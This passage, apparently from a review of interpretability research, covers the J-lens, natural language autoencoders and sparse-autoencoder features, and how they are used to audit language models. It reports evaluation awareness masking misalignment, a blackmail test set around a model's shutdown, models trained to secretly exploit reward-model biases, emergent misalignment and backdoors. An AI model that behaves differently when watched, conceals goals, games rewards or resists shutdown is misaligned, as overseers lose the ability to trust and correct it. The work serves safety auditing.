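The gain for J-lens vectors rises from about 1 in the first third of the model to roughly 10 in the middle layers, but it stays near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons write. Among dictionary features, those most closely aligned with the J-space have the highest gain.

A high gain shows that an MLP is sensitive to a direction, but not that it uses the direction as a representation of anything in particular. The measurement also feeds in each direction alone, whereas a real activation contains many at once. In the earlier middle layers, the most closely aligned dictionary features had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. Those directions may lie closer to the dictionary features than to any single token's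 vector.

Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors from one token to another especially well, without mixing them up. The researchers ablated the top 1% of heads by this measure. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when random heads in the same layers were ablated. The model could report an implanted concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore seem to matter more for making concepts available elsewhere than for predicting the next word directly.

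A further experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. To avoid simply blocking the answer, the researchers spared any token that was already among the model's ten most likely outputs. Removing vectors across the widest band had very different effects on different tasks:

- Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from near perfect to near zero.
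- Translation, summarization, analogies and writing sonnets dropped well below the level of the intact Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected.

Removing the vectors hurt performance on math problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. Written steps can apparently replace some of what the vectors contribute. Some of the drop in performance may also come from unusual activations, although the model could still do other tasks, so the removal did not simply break it.

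### Nanda's replication and reservations

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. They computed the average Jacobian from only 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually large. They also found tokens that seem to describe how the model is interpreting a sentence, such as Chinese characters for "what does this mean". These tokens became active on ambiguous sentences and appeared to affect how the model processed them.

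Nanda is convinced that models have a shared space in which they store intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. Nanda's main reasons are the swaps in questions with hidden steps and the order in which intermediate results appear during arithmetic. For example, with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's output in that order from earlier to later layers.

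One alternative explanation is that the model never takes two steps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" and arrive at "Paris". Swapping "France" would then work only because "France" and "Paris" share the "Frenchness" direction, so swapping either word should be about equally effective at a given depth. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden step was significantly more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But the two swaps were about equally effective in some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, so the explanation may hold for those.

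Nanda is less convinced by the more detailed claims about the J-space's structure, and suspects that some may not carry over to other models. Nanda also expects errors in a vector to matter more for intervening on activations than for reading them. An imperfect vector removes only part of a concept, and pushing harder to remove the rest also pushes the activation in irrelevant directions. When the model writes a long answer, steering against a word can also stop the model from writing it, and the rest of the answer may then change because the word is missing from the text rather than because the model has lost the concept.

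### What the names leave out

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. A model may represent "prompt injection" in one direction, but the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and a reader has to combine them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have a preliminary extension to longer phrases. They also report that they cannot interpret some readouts, and that the lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the model. They do not know whether those early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

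A list of tokens also says nothing about how concepts fit together. This is the gap between concepts and propositions that concerns Chalmers.

Even a clear token can be misleading. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The vectors together seem to represent a general topic, so an active "whale" vector is not good evidence that the model represents a whale. In a commentary with colleagues, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that many of the estimated 25 or so J-lens vectors active at once are facets of the same thing, and that the true number of separate contents is smaller.

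Later components can also read a concept from many sources. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons and found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

The largest gap is that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and they warn that a well-practiced behavior might bypass it entirely. This limits how far auditors can rely on the lens to find hidden intentions. They also compare the J-space with a theory of conscious access in humans, but the results of the swaps and ablations do not depend on that comparison or on whether the model is conscious.

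## What audits of released models show

Before releasing a model, some developers examine its activations for signs of deception or other unwanted behavior that its outputs do not reveal. They may rely on the names given to features, or on newer methods that turn activations into sentences. A wrong name or sentence can cause them to investigate a problem that does not exist or miss a real one.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

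Alignment evaluations put a model in an invented situation where it could misbehave. They are informative only if the model would act the same way in real use. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how this condition failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's measured misalignment rate was 0%, but it had recognized that it was being tested, which it did far better than earlier models.

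In Nanda's account, Anthropic's researchers dealt with the problem by a very simple method. They recorded the activations for a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and for another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

Subtracting this direction during the evaluations seemed to stop the model from treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could try to measure misalignment again.

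If a model misbehaves more often after researchers subtract v, its awareness of the test may have been suppressing the misbehavior. But v contains everything that differs between the two prompts, which may include more than the idea of a test, so subtracting it might also weaken the model's general caution. Researchers can check for general damage by subtracting random directions of the same size. To rule out a more specific mix-up, such as between "this is a test" and "someone is lying to me", they need directions built from other pairs of prompts.

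The Jacobian lens lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment evaluations, and that ablating those representations could bring out hidden malicious behavior. The lens also showed words related to leverage, manipulation and panic when the model's output mentioned none of these.

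Two further cases involved models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. The researchers could tell that these words fitted because they knew what each model had learned to do, but in an ordinary audit nobody knows this in advance.

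### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a whole activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers record an activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
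2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's starting vector. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the explanation, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. At the same time, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error.

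The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, an FVE of 0.7 means that an average squared error of 0.15 remains.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input, so the researchers started with a simpler task. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

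### What good reconstruction guarantees

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, contrasts the method with sparse autoencoders, whose outputs trained researchers have to interpret. An explanation in English is easier to read, but the training objective requires only that the reconstructor can recover roughly the right vector from the text, not that the text be true or even readable.

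The two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

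A false statement can also help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA produced an explanation that wrongly described a passage on Korean history as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. If the activation represented the topic of Korean royal records but no particular book, that explanation would still lead the reconstructor close to the right topic.

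To study such inventions, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the original texts. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training, although reconstruction kept improving. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims repeated in the explanations for several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

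These checks apply only to claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a king. Auditors care about claims such as whether the model suspected a test, and there is no similar way to check those. Themes and repeated claims may not be as trustworthy when they are about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. It also learned its style from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking.

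### Explanations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

NLA explanations alone cannot settle what a model represents, so the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for other evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

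The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports the hypothesis, because anyone with the data could confirm that the examples exist without trusting the NLA.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

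The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. The graph shows where the number came from but does not test that interpretation.

Researchers can also use NLAs to steer a model. They edit an explanation, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", changing rabbits to mice in the explanation made it end the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit could have worked simply because it promoted mouse-related words.

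A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit did not name an odd number or any other answer, so its effect suggests that the model used information about the reward. However, the behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

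### Measuring awareness the model does not express

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair. In the conversation they examined, the model did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, an NLA explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

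Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the NLA's explanations changed when the model's awareness should have changed. For each conversation, they took explanations at 50 random tokens in the model's replies and counted the model as aware if a grader found awareness in any of them. The grader agreed with human judgments on 97% of 186 explanations.

| Change that should affect awareness | Result |
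|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More than 5% of conversations counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% of Claude Code sessions |
| Steering toward or away from the idea of a test | Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Measured awareness was equal or lower in all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

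In 7 of the 10 evaluations in the first row, the model never expressed awareness in words. The 4% figure comes from 2 of 50 sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% provides little evidence.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a probability *q* of being flagged by mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in a conversation would be

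1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

An error rate of 1% per explanation would then flag about 39% of conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

The steering result is a weaker check on the NLA than it looks. The researchers added the "test" direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA might report that direction even if the model did not use it. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem because it changes only the text, but it may remove wording that the verbalizer recognizes. On some standard coding problems, the explanations named the benchmark, and the verbalizer could associate that format with testing more readily than the original model did.

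The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail evaluation, the model expressed awareness in words more often than the NLA detected it. Only a small part of each long reply mentioned a test, so randomly chosen tokens often came from other parts. But even the explanations for tokens next to the mentions of a test did not mention awareness.

### Auditing a model with a known hidden objective

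A fairer test of an auditing tool uses a model whose hidden behavior is already known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved oddly. The agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models.

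Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA's explanations referred to "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

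An NLA gave no advantage when an agent could search only the pretraining data, where the agent usually found the Oxford documents quickly anyway. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer included specific biases but never the concept that united them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also broadened an earlier grading rule to count evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rule gave it too little credit.

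The successes show less clearly what the activations represent. The researchers made the verbalizer from the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents. When an explanation mentioned the study, the activation may have represented it, or something in the activation may have led the verbalizer to draw on its training. The explanation can help an auditor find the cause of the behavior in either case, but determining what the model represented while choosing the chocolate requires telling the two apart.

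### Persona features in GPT-4o

Sparse autoencoders have also had successes in this kind of work. A 2025 OpenAI study by Miles Wang and others examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after such training and found several that they called "misaligned persona" features. One, the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

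Steering the original model toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. The feature's activity could also help predict whether a newly trained model would be misaligned. The texts that activated the feature, its effect on the output and its activity after training all fit a similar description, which makes an accidental match much less likely.

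The experiments do not fully settle what the feature should be called. A feature for malicious speech in general might fire on the same quotations and have much the same effect as a feature for a type of character. To justify the word "persona", researchers would have to show that the feature also brings out such a character's non-toxic traits. A developer who only needs a warning that training has gone wrong can use the feature without knowing which of the two it represents.

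### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got less encouraging results in 2025 when it tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on new kinds of request. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalized worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

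This matches the larger comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, and it matters more for safety because people who want to misuse a model keep changing how they phrase their requests. Nanda, whose team ran the tests, agrees with Peng, Movva and colleagues that SAEs help in searching for unknown concepts but that simpler methods do better with known ones.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a broader shift from trying to reverse engineer networks to working directly on problems that matter for advanced AI. Nanda explains that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction and interpretability scores without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. It now looks for proxy tasks, which have objective results today and resemble something researchers will need later. One example is making a current model stop treating an evaluation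 as a test.

Individual neurons have since done somewhat better as detectors. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models by their top-activating passages, their descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because no labelled examples guided the choice, the results also test the descriptions, which were accurate enough to find useful neurons. The advantage over keyword search suggests that the neurons responded to more than a few telltale words.

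The same neurons steered behavior about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. In another test, they studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and someone who only questioned the model could easily miss the difference.

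### Hypotheses and certification

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, instead of on a complete account of how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigations of harmful incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

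Auditors who read only a model's outputs may miss reasoning that the model does not write down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

A readout can be worth using long before it is reliable enough to certify that a model has no hidden intention. Suppose 10% of a set of suspicious conversations involve such an intention, and a readout reports it in 30% of those cases and in 4% of the others. These are invented figures, but they show how differently a report and a silence count:

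| What the readout does | Probability of a hidden intention afterward |
|---|---|
| Reports one | 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.036) ≈ 45% |
| Reports nothing | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.864) ≈ 7% |

A report raises the probability of what it describes enough to justify a closer look, while the absence of a report barely lowers it. The mention of Russian in Opus 4.6 justified a closer look even if some details were wrong, because the hypothesis it suggested could be checked against the training data.

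Certification would require knowing how often the readout misses a hidden intention, which is hard to measure when nobody knows which models have one. Tests on deliberately misaligned models give some idea, but the intentions in these models may be easier to put into words than those that arise by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Coverage is also limited, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

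A positive report is not conclusive by itself. Nanda gives the example of a model that leaves a serious security flaw in monitoring code, either deliberately or because it was confused. Developers are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous case for one explanation. A "deception" feature that was active while the model wrote the flawed code would be a reason to investigate, but the feature could be responding to the subject of the code, since monitoring software exists partly to catch deception.
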